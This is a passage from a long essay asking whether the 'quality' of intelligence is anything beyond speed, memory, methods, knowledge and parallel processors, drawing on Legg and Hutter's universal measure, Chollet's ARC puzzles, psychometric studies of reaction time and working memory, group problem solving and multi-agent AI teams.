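Doubling the speed of Birch's original chips halves the time it takes on every puzzle and lets it solve three more within the hour, so this is only a gain in speed. The manual hardly changes the time Birch takes on puzzles it could already solve, but lets it solve in minutes several that it had failed to solve in a thousand hours. By the jump test, the manual improved the quality of Birch's intelligence. But the manual consists entirely of teachable methods, and methods are one of the five ingredients. Memory can produce jumps too, since a puzzle that requires holding eight facts at once may be impossible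 for a mind that can hold only seven. The test can therefore show that quality is different from speed, as can algorithms that beat any fixed speed-up, but not that it is anything more than the five ingredients.

A deadline can make a small gain in speed look like a jump in quality. If Birch needs 61 minutes to solve a puzzle, it fails under a one-hour limit, but a slightly faster chip would let it succeed. Repeated attempts can also look like better quality, as another participant said of experiments. If a system picks the right one of two answers only 60 per cent of the time, the majority answer from 101 independent attempts will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only the final answers will think the system has become much cleverer.

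### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The comparison of Alder and Birch depends on which puzzles the owner happened to choose. Grace had suggested that researchers look for better measures of general intelligence and try to separate quality from speed. The best-known general measure is older than her suggestion. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence*, collected dozens of definitions and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

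Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything, such as a game or an exam, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

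K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. A ten-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit description gives about a millionth. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave more weight to simple ones because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects using simplicity to justify the weights.

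The formula gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because it does well in only one, fairly complicated environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. Legg and Hutter describe two ways to improve the crude program. If it remembers its last two actions instead of one, it can do well in an environment that rewards it for alternating. If it also plans two steps ahead, it will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing at first, to get the larger reward on the way down. These gains come from memory and a method of planning, so at least at the bottom of the scale, higher intelligence requires nothing beyond the properties already listed.

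Legg and Hutter deliberately left the amount of computing an agent uses out of their formula. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They consider efficient use of computing an important goal for AI research, but not part of intelligence itself.

Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses. The agent and the environment also take turns, so the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. A person who thought the same thoughts ten thousand times as fast would therefore get the same score. But a person who used the extra speed to consider more options before each move might score much higher, and because Υ measures only how good the choices are, it would not distinguish this from better judgement.

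The highest possible score belongs to a hypothetical agent called AIXI. At each step it considers every environment in E that is consistent with what has happened so far, weights them by simplicity and takes the action with the best expected reward. Its method can be described in a sentence, and it is unbeatable on average because it has more computing power than any machine could supply. This fits the reduction claim well, but only in principle. Nobody can run AIXI, so it provides little evidence about whether real minds get their results in the same way.

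Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. A tester has to settle for a sample of environments, as the owner of Alder and Birch settled for 100 puzzles.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

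In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, rather than how well it performs. His measure is roughly the skill gained divided by the prior knowledge and experience used, with more credit for tasks that are less like the ones the learner has practised.

Suppose two people who know equally little about chess reach the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000. By Chollet's measure, the first has learned chess a hundred times as efficiently. A program that comes with a library of expert openings gets less credit for playing well, because the library counts as prior knowledge. The measure would therefore distinguish the two students who know the same on the day of the exam.

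A high score wouldn't prove that the learner had a separate quality, though. The learner might get more out of each game because it spends longer reviewing it afterwards, which takes more computing, or because someone has taught it how to study. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of AI systems on Chollet's puzzles, found that some systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

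A typical ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows an unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is meant to be new to the solver and to require only the basic knowledge that all humans share, such as what an object is and how to count.

Scores on these tests have risen quickly. The top score in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of puzzles, was 24 per cent (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Entrants have to work offline with limited hardware; outside the competition, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has reached 95.8 per cent. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78 per cent in July 2026 to 100 per cent in November, according to the leaderboard kept by ARC Prize, the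 organisation behind the tests.

GPT-6.2 got its perfect score in a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7 per cent with that fuller memory. In the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, Claude scored 81.2 per cent and GPT-6.2 scored 70.3. Because the ranking changes with the memory set-up, neither result alone shows that one model has the better kind of mind.

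Some of the other gains came from methods that people can write down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3. For the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, several copies of a model write and test programs separately, and another copy revises their answers. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, each copy keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Frieder concludes that the scores came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. We would expect this if quality were a loose name for several ordinary things. But the underlying models also improved between 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from methods that an older model could have used just as well.

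ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* comes closest to testing Chollet's measure directly, because it compares the model with people. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions that successful players needed. Astra needed fewer on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore learned the games from less experience than a typical person. However, this comparison counts only experience within the game, while Chollet's definition also covers what the learner brings to it. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If that training helped with the games, Astra may still be the less efficient learner overall.

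Critics also doubt that the puzzles measure intelligence in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may only measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Its next benchmark, due in early 2027, is supposed to require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Birch seemed unable to come up with new ideas, since it could follow the manual but couldn't have written it.

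### Whether there is a single scale

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's ratio both assume that it makes sense to combine many abilities into one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any such number is arbitrary. They imagine someone who lists all the types of task, decides how much each should count and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no correct way to weigh, for example, locating objects in a cluttered room against solving verbal puzzles.

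Legg and Hutter's answer is to let simplicity fix the weights. But the length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the computer it is written for, and they concede that switching to a different computer can change which of two agents comes out ahead. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the computer is simple, but they have no fully satisfactory way to choose the computer.

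The writer Kevin Kelly takes a similar view in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than us at other things. He concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

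This goes too far, because some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If Alder can solve all of Birch's 30 puzzles and 50 more, Alder scores higher however much each puzzle counts. The weights matter only if Birch can solve some puzzles that Alder can't. An AI that was at least as good as people at every intellectual task, and better at many, would be smarter than humans on any scale. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that no such AI is likely to exist, but that is a prediction, not a claim about what the words mean.

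The lack of a single scale doesn't settle whether quality is a separate property. The reduction claim already allows minds to differ in five ways, and the squirrel's feat, for example, is one of memory. But the lack of a scale does mean that if built-in design contributes something beyond the five ingredients, that contribution may differ for each kind of task. An inborn gift for recognising tunes needn't help anyone find a fake coin. Saying that one mind has a higher quality than another would then be shorthand for a list of the problems that it alone can solve, and each problem would need its own tests.

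People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so something like a single scale of intelligence seems to exist among people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a correlation found in one species may not hold for other kinds of mind. A person with a very high IQ score is probably good at many things that aren't on the test, but an AI with the same score may not be.

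## Faster processors and more of them

Speed and extra processors are the easiest ingredients to add to a machine, because its owner can buy a faster chip or start another copy of the program without changing it. Brains are harder to speed up, but psychologists have compared quick people with slow ones, and groups with individuals. If enough speed or enough helpers could make up for any difference in quality, the claim that quality reduces to these ingredients would need little further support. Whether they can depends heavily on the problem.

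### What a constant speed-up buys

If a computer becomes a million times faster, a calculation that would have taken a million days, or about 2,700 years, takes one day. People can then get answers within their lifetimes that they otherwise couldn't.

The same gain helps much less when each added element doubles the work. Suppose a museum wants to spend as much of its budget as possible on paintings from a dealer's list, and a computer works out the total price of every possible selection. Each painting is either in or out, so three paintings give eight selections and four give sixteen. If the computer can get through a list of 40 paintings in a day, a computer a million times faster can get through only about 60, because twenty more paintings multiply the work by 1,048,576. If the museum just wanted to compare every painting with every other, the work would grow with the square of the list's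 length, and the faster computer could handle a list 1,000 times as long.

Suppose a rival computer with the same chip gets through 80 paintings in a week. The museum's computer would have to be more than a hundred billion times faster to do that by checking every selection. The rival may instead split the list into two halves of 40, work out the totals for each half, sort them, and look for the pair, one from each half, that comes closest to the budget. That takes only a few times as much work as the original 40 paintings, plus enough memory for about two trillion totals. In that case, what looks like a separate quality by the exchange test is a better method and more memory, and the museum could install both.

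Unlike extra processors, faster ones shorten work whose steps have to happen in order. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes time as the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane and the internal combustion engine simultaneously. Human neurons fire about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in a row, however many neurons work in parallel. A processor from 2013 could run about 10^14 steps in a day. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. A processor's step is far simpler than a remark, but no group of people could build a chain of reasoning with anywhere near 10^14 steps.

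How much a field would speed up if its researchers thought faster depends on what they are waiting for. Yudkowsky's example of a field that moves as fast as its members can think was theoretical mathematics, as it was in 2013. His opposite example was astronomy, where doubling everyone's thinking speed would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". A rough way to tell the two kinds of field apart is to check whether their laboratories close at night. If they do, the researchers' need for sleep is probably a bigger obstacle than the equipment. Faster thinkers would want to build faster instruments, but construction takes longer than rewriting a program.

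### Quick people and high scorers

Psychologists have asked whether people who react faster are also more intelligent. They usually measure intelligence by the general factor, or g, a statistical summary of how well someone does across many different mental tests.

In *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) compared g with speed in 122 people aged 18 to 60. The participants took two long intelligence tests. In two other sessions, about eight months apart, they did very easy tasks while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In one task, a cross appeared in one of up to four squares, and they pressed the matching key. In another, they saw up to five digits, then decided whether a further digit was among them. Almost everyone gets these tasks right, so clever methods can't help much, and people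 differ mainly in how long they take.

Reaction speed had a correlation of .43 with g. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that can be predicted from the other, here about 18 per cent. Brain recordings showed a much stronger relationship. After each stimulus, the brain's electrical activity goes through a series of peaks. The later peaks, from about a fifth of a second onwards, are associated with attention and the updating of memory, and they came earlier in people with a higher g. The correlation was −.89, so their timing accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in g. The first peaks, at about a tenth of a second, came slightly later in high scorers, so their brains weren't faster at every stage. Schubert and colleagues concluded that general intelligence is little more than the speed of higher-order processing.

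The figure of 80 per cent, which would strongly support the reduction claim, has not held up. In *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023) repeated the work with 148 people and analysed the recordings in several ways to check whether the earlier result depended on technical choices. The correlations ranged from −.49 to −.78, and on average the timing of the later peaks accounted for 35 per cent of the differences in g. The researchers called the earlier −.89 a likely overestimate. Even 35 per cent is a lot for a measure taken during a task as easy as pressing the key that matches a cross.

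People with faster reaction times tend to score higher on reasoning tests, and time limits seem to explain only part of this. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* reports a study of 200 people aged 17 to 30, who had three or four minutes for each part of a reasoning test. The correlation between their reaction times and their reasoning was −.42, and it weakened to −.32 after a statistical correction for running out of time. The kind of speed mattered more than the time limit. The part of people's reaction time that stayed the same on easier and harder versions of the task was almost uncorrelated with reasoning (−.07), while the extra time they took when there were more places to watch had a correlation of −.48.

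The differences in speed are also fairly small. In the 2017 experiment, participants took an average of 477 milliseconds to respond to the cross with four squares, and a fairly quick participant, one standard deviation from the average, was about a sixth faster. If a slow mind were only slow, a few extra minutes in the hour would make up for it. The person who failed to solve the coin puzzle in a month of evenings could hardly have failed because each step took a sixth longer. Speed could still matter indirectly, if ideas fade from working memory before a slow mind can use them. Schubert and colleagues similarly suggested in 2017 that faster processing improves working memory by clearing away irrelevant information sooner.

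### Making people faster with nicotine

None of these correlations shows that speed causes high scores, so Schubert's group tried to speed people up. *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants took nicotine through the skin on one occasion and a placebo on another. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. On nicotine, participants answered the question about the digits faster, and one of the later peaks in their brain activity came earlier, but their intelligence test scores did not change significantly. The researchers took this to contradict theories that greater speed causes greater intelligence.

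The figures are less decisive than that. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, reports 47 participants. If nicotine had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed would occur by chance 2.6 per cent of the time for reaction times, 1 per cent for the brain response and 7.8 per cent for test scores. Researchers usually accept a result if that figure is below 5 per cent, so the test-score result missed the cut-off, but this doesn't show that nicotine had no effect on scores. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 8 per cent of the variation in reaction times and 5 per cent of the variation in test scores, which are similar amounts.

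Nicotine may also make people less accurate. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes an experiment with 24 non-smokers in which a researcher at the University of Copenhagen set out to measure how well people processed what they saw separately from how fast they pressed a button. She concluded that nicotine made people faster but less accurate. If so, a loss of accuracy could have hidden a gain from speed in Schubert's experiment. Schubert's experiment is better evidence against the idea that a small boost to speed makes people noticeably cleverer than against the idea that a large one would.

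Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, suggest that the organisation of brain networks affects both speed and intelligence. Better-insulated nerve fibres, for example, carry signals faster and also improve the connections between regions. On this view, quick reactions would be a sign of a well-organised brain, and that organisation would be mainly responsible for intelligence. In the terms of the reduction claim, this sounds more like built-in design than processing speed.

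*The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency* (Weigard, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that some of what psychologists call mental speed isn't speed. Weigard and colleagues treat a simple decision as a race in which evidence builds up for each possible answer until one reaches a threshold. Suppose one person gathers evidence for the right answer at 3 units a second and for the wrong answer at 1, while another person's rates are 6 and 4. The second person is faster overall, but the right answer leads by 2 units a second in both cases. Weigard and colleagues call the average of the rates speed and the difference between them efficiency.

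The estimates of efficiency and speed came from a task in which people said whether each picture matched the one they had seen two pictures earlier. Among 1,065 adults and 9,104 children, efficiency accounted for about 20 per cent of the differences in overall cognitive scores, and speed for less than 1 per cent. The task relies on working memory, which may have inflated the figure for efficiency. In an easier version, where people only had to recognise one target picture, efficiency accounted for 5 per cent among the adults and 15 per cent among the children, and speed still accounted for almost nothing. The ability to pick out relevant information doesn't seem to be a matter of speed, so a defender of the reduction claim would have to explain it through memory, knowledge or a teachable method.

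### Dividing the work

Extra processors help only with the parts of a job that can go on at the same time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967, and engineers now express it with a formula known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of processors. Suppose a report would take one person 100 hours. Colleagues could share 95 of those hours, but one person has to spend the other five deciding what the report should say. With ten people the report takes 14.5 hours, with a hundred just under six, and with a thousand about five hours and six minutes. Adding people can't get it below five hours, so the gain never passes 20-fold. One person who worked a thousand times as fast would finish in six minutes.

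The law overestimates how fast teams work because it leaves out the time members spend talking to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a large team that needs everyone to stay informed can be slower than a small one.

Bostrom argues that some problems are beyond any number of ordinary minds. A crowd will make little progress on a problem with many interdependent parts, because such a problem has a small f. But a single mind that solves it may only be getting through the steps faster. The crowd's failure is therefore not enough to show that the single mind has any advantage other than speed.

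### More people, more chances

Numbers can help even if nobody divides the work, since each extra person is another chance of success. In the 1930s the psychologist Marjorie Shaw found that groups solved more puzzles than individuals, and she credited the way their members interacted. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, argued that the members' ability could explain the difference without any help from interaction. If each person has a probability p of solving a puzzle alone, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is

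P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person working alone has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.01, ten people have about a 10 per cent chance and a hundred have a 63 per cent chance. When p is 0, even a billion people have no chance. Hoppe's *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* tested this formula as a baseline for judging groups. A group has to do better than the formula predicts to show that working together helped.

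The formula assumes that someone who has the right answer can convince the others, which is reasonable for puzzles whose solutions are obvious once pointed out. It also assumes that one person finds the whole solution in a single step. Lorge and Solomon's second model allows a puzzle to have stages, with the group moving on as soon as any member completes the current one. If there are two stages and each person has a 10 per cent chance of completing each, one person alone has a 1 per cent chance of completing both. When ten people work separately, the chance that at least one of them completes both is 10 per cent, but if they share their progress, the group's chance is 42 per cent. If half the members can do only the first stage and half only the second, the group can succeed even though no member could do so alone.

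The success rate p is ambiguous in a way that matters for the quality of intelligence. A rate of 1 per cent could mean either that everyone has a 1 per cent chance at each attempt, or that one person in a hundred can always solve the puzzle and the others never can. In both cases, a random group of a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it. In the first case, one ordinary person could do as well as the group by making a hundred fresh attempts, so speed or patience would close the gap. In the second, the group is useful only because it may contain someone who can solve the puzzle. To find out which is true, a researcher would have to let the people who failed try many more times, which a comparison of groups with individuals doesn't do.

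Groups often do about as well as their best member. In one experiment in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people had to work out a rule from examples, and groups with plenty of time and evidence matched the best individuals. In another, groups given more information proposed more ideas that had emerged only in the group, but very few of these were correct. This fits the view that groups help more by finding and recognising good answers than by producing answers that no member could have reached.

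### Whether one fast mind can replace a group

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace argued that anything a group can do, a comparably fast mind can do at least as well. A mind a hundred times as fast as a person's, for example, could do the work of a hundred people one after another. A group can use its numbers only on work that divides into parallel parts, it loses time to communication, and none of its members is as fast as the single mind.

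She noticed one apparent exception. People in groups often have different knowledge and approaches, which can make a group much more productive than any one member. She answered that a single fast system could also take different approaches at different times, so this is not an advantage of groups as such.

Grace's answer is convincing for knowledge. If a hundred specialists each trained for ten years, a mind a hundred times as fast could learn all their specialities in ten years. Her answer also works for an AI system that can switch between programs. It is weaker for a fast human mind, which would bring the same habits and blind spots to every attempt. And if one of the specialists has an inborn talent that can't be taught, more speed won't supply it. So whether her answer covers every group depends on whether people differ in built-in design, which is the question at issue.

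A chess game in 1999 partly tested a group against a single mind. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them and a fifth master gave advice. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put so much effort into anything.

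Yudkowsky thinks the World Team played at a far higher level against Kasparov than its strongest members could have alone, so numbers helped. But the team had thousands of players and still lost. He points out that many of the voters weren't good enough to contribute, and that a member who had studied a position in depth couldn't copy that understanding into other members' heads and had to explain it in words. He later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had been reading the team's public forum during the game, while they couldn't read his thoughts, and that this substantially weakens the evidence. Even without that problem, the result wouldn't explain why Kasparov was better. He had a great deal of chess knowledge and excellent methods, both of which the reduction claim allows for.

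Yudkowsky thinks science gains surprisingly little from having more scientists, even though it gives people many chances to work together. There were far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he doesn't think the world changed more in the later period. An extra decade seems to him much more valuable than extra people. This could be because discoveries mostly depend on earlier discoveries, but he is more inclined to blame the way humans organise science, where communication is slow and a few leading figures get most of the attention.

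One participant in Grace's reading group doubted that a larger population would produce more Einsteins, or at least more that anyone noticed. The participant used four lists of important advances to calculate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. On that view, most of MegaEarth's 700,000 living geniuses might go unread, because scientists can read only so many papers and tend to read the ones that others already cite.

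The lists may exaggerate the decline, since their compilers tend to pick the one or two most impressive things from each period, however many there were. Another participant offered a different explanation from working with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were simple enough that many people could have done them. Within a few years, a publishable experiment meant stacking several perfectly clean layers and placing tiny wires between them. If later discoveries are harder, output per scientist will fall even if every scientist contributes. The same participant asked whether progress would continue at its present rate if we cut science back to its size in the 1700s. It surely wouldn't, so the number of scientists must make some difference, but nobody in the discussion had evidence to distinguish between the explanations.

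### Whether some groups are better than others at everything

If groups of the same size and ability differed consistently in what they could do, the number of processors would matter less than how they worked together. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence, by analogy with g. The factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took roughly equal turns speaking.

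In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which the members' own IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women, which had seemed to matter in the original work, made no difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from Woolley's group the same year and argued that the evidence for a single factor was weak. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others analysed data from more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that how people worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

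The disagreement may not matter much for the reduction claim. If Bates and Gupta are right, a good group is mostly a group of good members, and we still have to explain what makes the members good. If Woolley and Riedl are right, the extra ability comes from how members divide the work and listen to each other. Some of that can be taught, such as a rule that everyone speaks in turn, and counts as a method belonging to the group. Skill at reading emotions may be partly inborn, but a group of ordinary people without it communicates badly rather than lacking some further collective quality.

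### Teams of AI agents

AI systems can avoid some of the problems that hold human groups back. Yudkowsky noted that AIs in the World Team's position could have copied chess skill from one to another, whereas humans have to train each player separately. Developers can also compare teams of language models with single ones directly by running several copies as agents that search, use tools and message each other.

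Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team of agents, one of which directed the others, scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. In one task the agents had to list the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one at a time and failed. This task is almost an ideal case for Amdahl's law, because each company can be looked up independently. But Anthropic estimated that such teams also process about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. On a separate test of web browsing, the amount of text alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A single agent that processed as much text as the team might have closed much of the gap.

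*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published by Yubin Kim and colleagues in December 2025, made a fairer comparison by keeping tools and computing budgets the same across 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On financial analysis, which divides easily, teams with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than single agents. On a planning task in which every action changed what was possible next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Amdahl's law alone would predict no gain on such a task, but coordination caused a loss because agents that use part of a fixed computing budget for messages have less left for planning. Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good.

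Teams of models don't always make good use of their best member either. Aneesh Pappu and colleagues found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) that teams left to organise themselves did up to 37.6 per cent worse than their most expert agent, even when the expert was identified to the others. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams compromised more. Human groups in the rule-finding experiment, by contrast, matched their best individuals. These measurements come from models that have since been replaced, so the gains and losses have probably changed in size, and better training for teamwork could remove some of the losses.

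Copies of one model also violate the assumption in Lorge and Solomon's formula that each member has an independent chance. A hundred people attempting the coin puzzle have had different teachers and will probably start in different places, whereas a hundred copies of one model have learned from the same text. If a gap in that text leads one copy to misread a problem, most of the others are likely to misread it too. Replacing half the copies with a different model would often work better, even if that model is slightly weaker on average.

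## How much a mind can hold at once

Extra speed and helpers may be no use if an idea has more parts than anyone can keep in mind at once. A hundred people can each understand one part of a proof without any of them seeing why the whole proof works. If some minds can hold more parts at once than others, an apparent difference in the quality of their intelligence may just be a difference in memory.

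Psychologists usually measure working memory by giving people something to remember and something to do with it. In a digit span test, a person hears a string of digits and repeats it forwards or backwards. In operation span, the person checks a series of sums and then recalls the answers in order. Scores vary from test to test, partly because people can group items and remember each group as one. According to Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four*, the underlying limit is steadier, at three to five meaningful items for young adults.

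### Ideas with too many parts

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argued that the important limit is on how many things a person can relate in a single step. "A mountain is bigger than a molehill" relates two things. If Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Carl, then working out that Ann is taller than Carl relates three, because neither fact gives the answer alone. A child who can keep only one of the facts in mind won't reach the conclusion even with more time. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things and most five-year-olds three, and the limit for young adults is about four.

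Halford needed problems that adults couldn't easily break into smaller parts, so he tested them with statistical interactions. Suppose a bakery finds that customers prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes, then freshness and flavour interact. If icing increases that difference between the flavours, three variables interact. If icing increases it more for rich cakes than for low-fat ones, four variables interact, which most readers will find hard to follow.

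In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and three colleagues gave 30 academics sets of graphs showing interactions between two to five invented variables, and asked them to complete a sentence describing each interaction. The participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Afterwards they made remarks such as "I kept losing information", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment. They were used to interpreting this sort of data and had the graphs in front of them, so they must have been losing track of the comparison they were building.

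Thirty people is a small sample, and some of the difficulty may have come from reading a long, awkward sentence about five variables. Still, guessing is different from being slow, because working faster wouldn't help someone who can't put the comparison together. In a 2005 University of Queensland press release, Halford added that an overloaded worker may give up, or may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision. People who simplify the task may never find out that they hadn't understood something.

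### Whether reasoning is little more than working memory

In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal compared 15 tests of reasoning with six of working memory in four samples of people. After they adjusted statistically for the peculiarities of individual tests, the two abilities correlated at .80 to .90, so either one predicted 64 to 81 per cent of the variance in the other. They concluded that reasoning ability was little more than working memory capacity.

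The evidence from other samples was weaker. *Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) combined 86 samples and found an average correlation of .48 between the two abilities, or about 23 per cent of the differences between people. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues replied that faulty methods had made this an underestimate, and got .85 when they reanalysed the data. A third group got .72 using only the 14 data sets that measured each ability with several tests. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the dispute and put the overlap at about 50 to 60 per cent.

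Even this correlation may be too high. Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic problems to measure both abilities in some of their samples, so anyone good at arithmetic would have scored well on both. Motivation could have a similar effect, since a bored participant is likely to do worse on both. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) describes a study in which the correlation fell from .94 to .74 once the researchers accounted for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age.

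Time limits made an even bigger difference. In another experiment that Chuderski describes, working memory accounted for all the differences in reasoning when people had to hurry, but only 36 per cent when they had almost unlimited time. The lower figure is more relevant to the person who worked on the coin puzzle for a month. Working memory may determine how well people reason in a hurry but explain less than half of the differences in what they can eventually work out.

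Hagemann and colleagues also tried interfering with people's working memory. Sixty students solved visual reasoning puzzles while a metronome ticked once a second. One group had to say a random digit after every tick, which demands constant attention. The others counted from one to four, pressed keys in a fixed order or ignored the metronome. Only the random digits lowered scores, and they accounted for 15 per cent of the differences in scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with working memory tests instead of puzzles, the distractions accounted for 40 per cent. If reasoning were simply working memory, the same distractions should have affected both about equally.

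These percentages measure the harm done by the distraction, not how much of the ordinary difference between two people is due to memory. But counting from one to four did no harm, and repeating digits backwards is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as repeating them forwards. Both findings suggest that reasoning depends less on how much people can store than on how well they control what they do with it. The contrast may not be so sharp, since Unsworth and Engle, in *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*, found that simple and complex memory tests largely measure the same processes. Still, if control matters more, calling the ability "memory" makes the reduction claim look better supported than it is, because control of attention can't simply be added the way memory can be added to a computer, and some of it may be built-in design.

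In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017), John Duncan and colleagues tried to remove the demand on memory from reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle showed a grid with one drawing missing, and each drawing combined three features that followed separate rules. Participants drew the answer one feature at a time, so they didn't have to remember one part while working out the next, and in one experiment there was no time limit. People with low scores on reasoning tests still made many mistakes, but these largely disappeared when the researchers put each feature in its own grid. In *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (2022), O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues found that separate grids also helped 115 children aged six to ten, although low scorers benefited no more than high scorers.

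The adult experiment is close to a matched-resources test. A gap remained even with the demands on memory and speed much reduced, and it seems to have come from differences in how well people split a problem into parts. Splitting could be a teachable method, but the researchers did it themselves. To show that teaching closes the gap, they would have to teach low scorers to split problems and then give them new puzzles in the ordinary layout.

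### Training working memory

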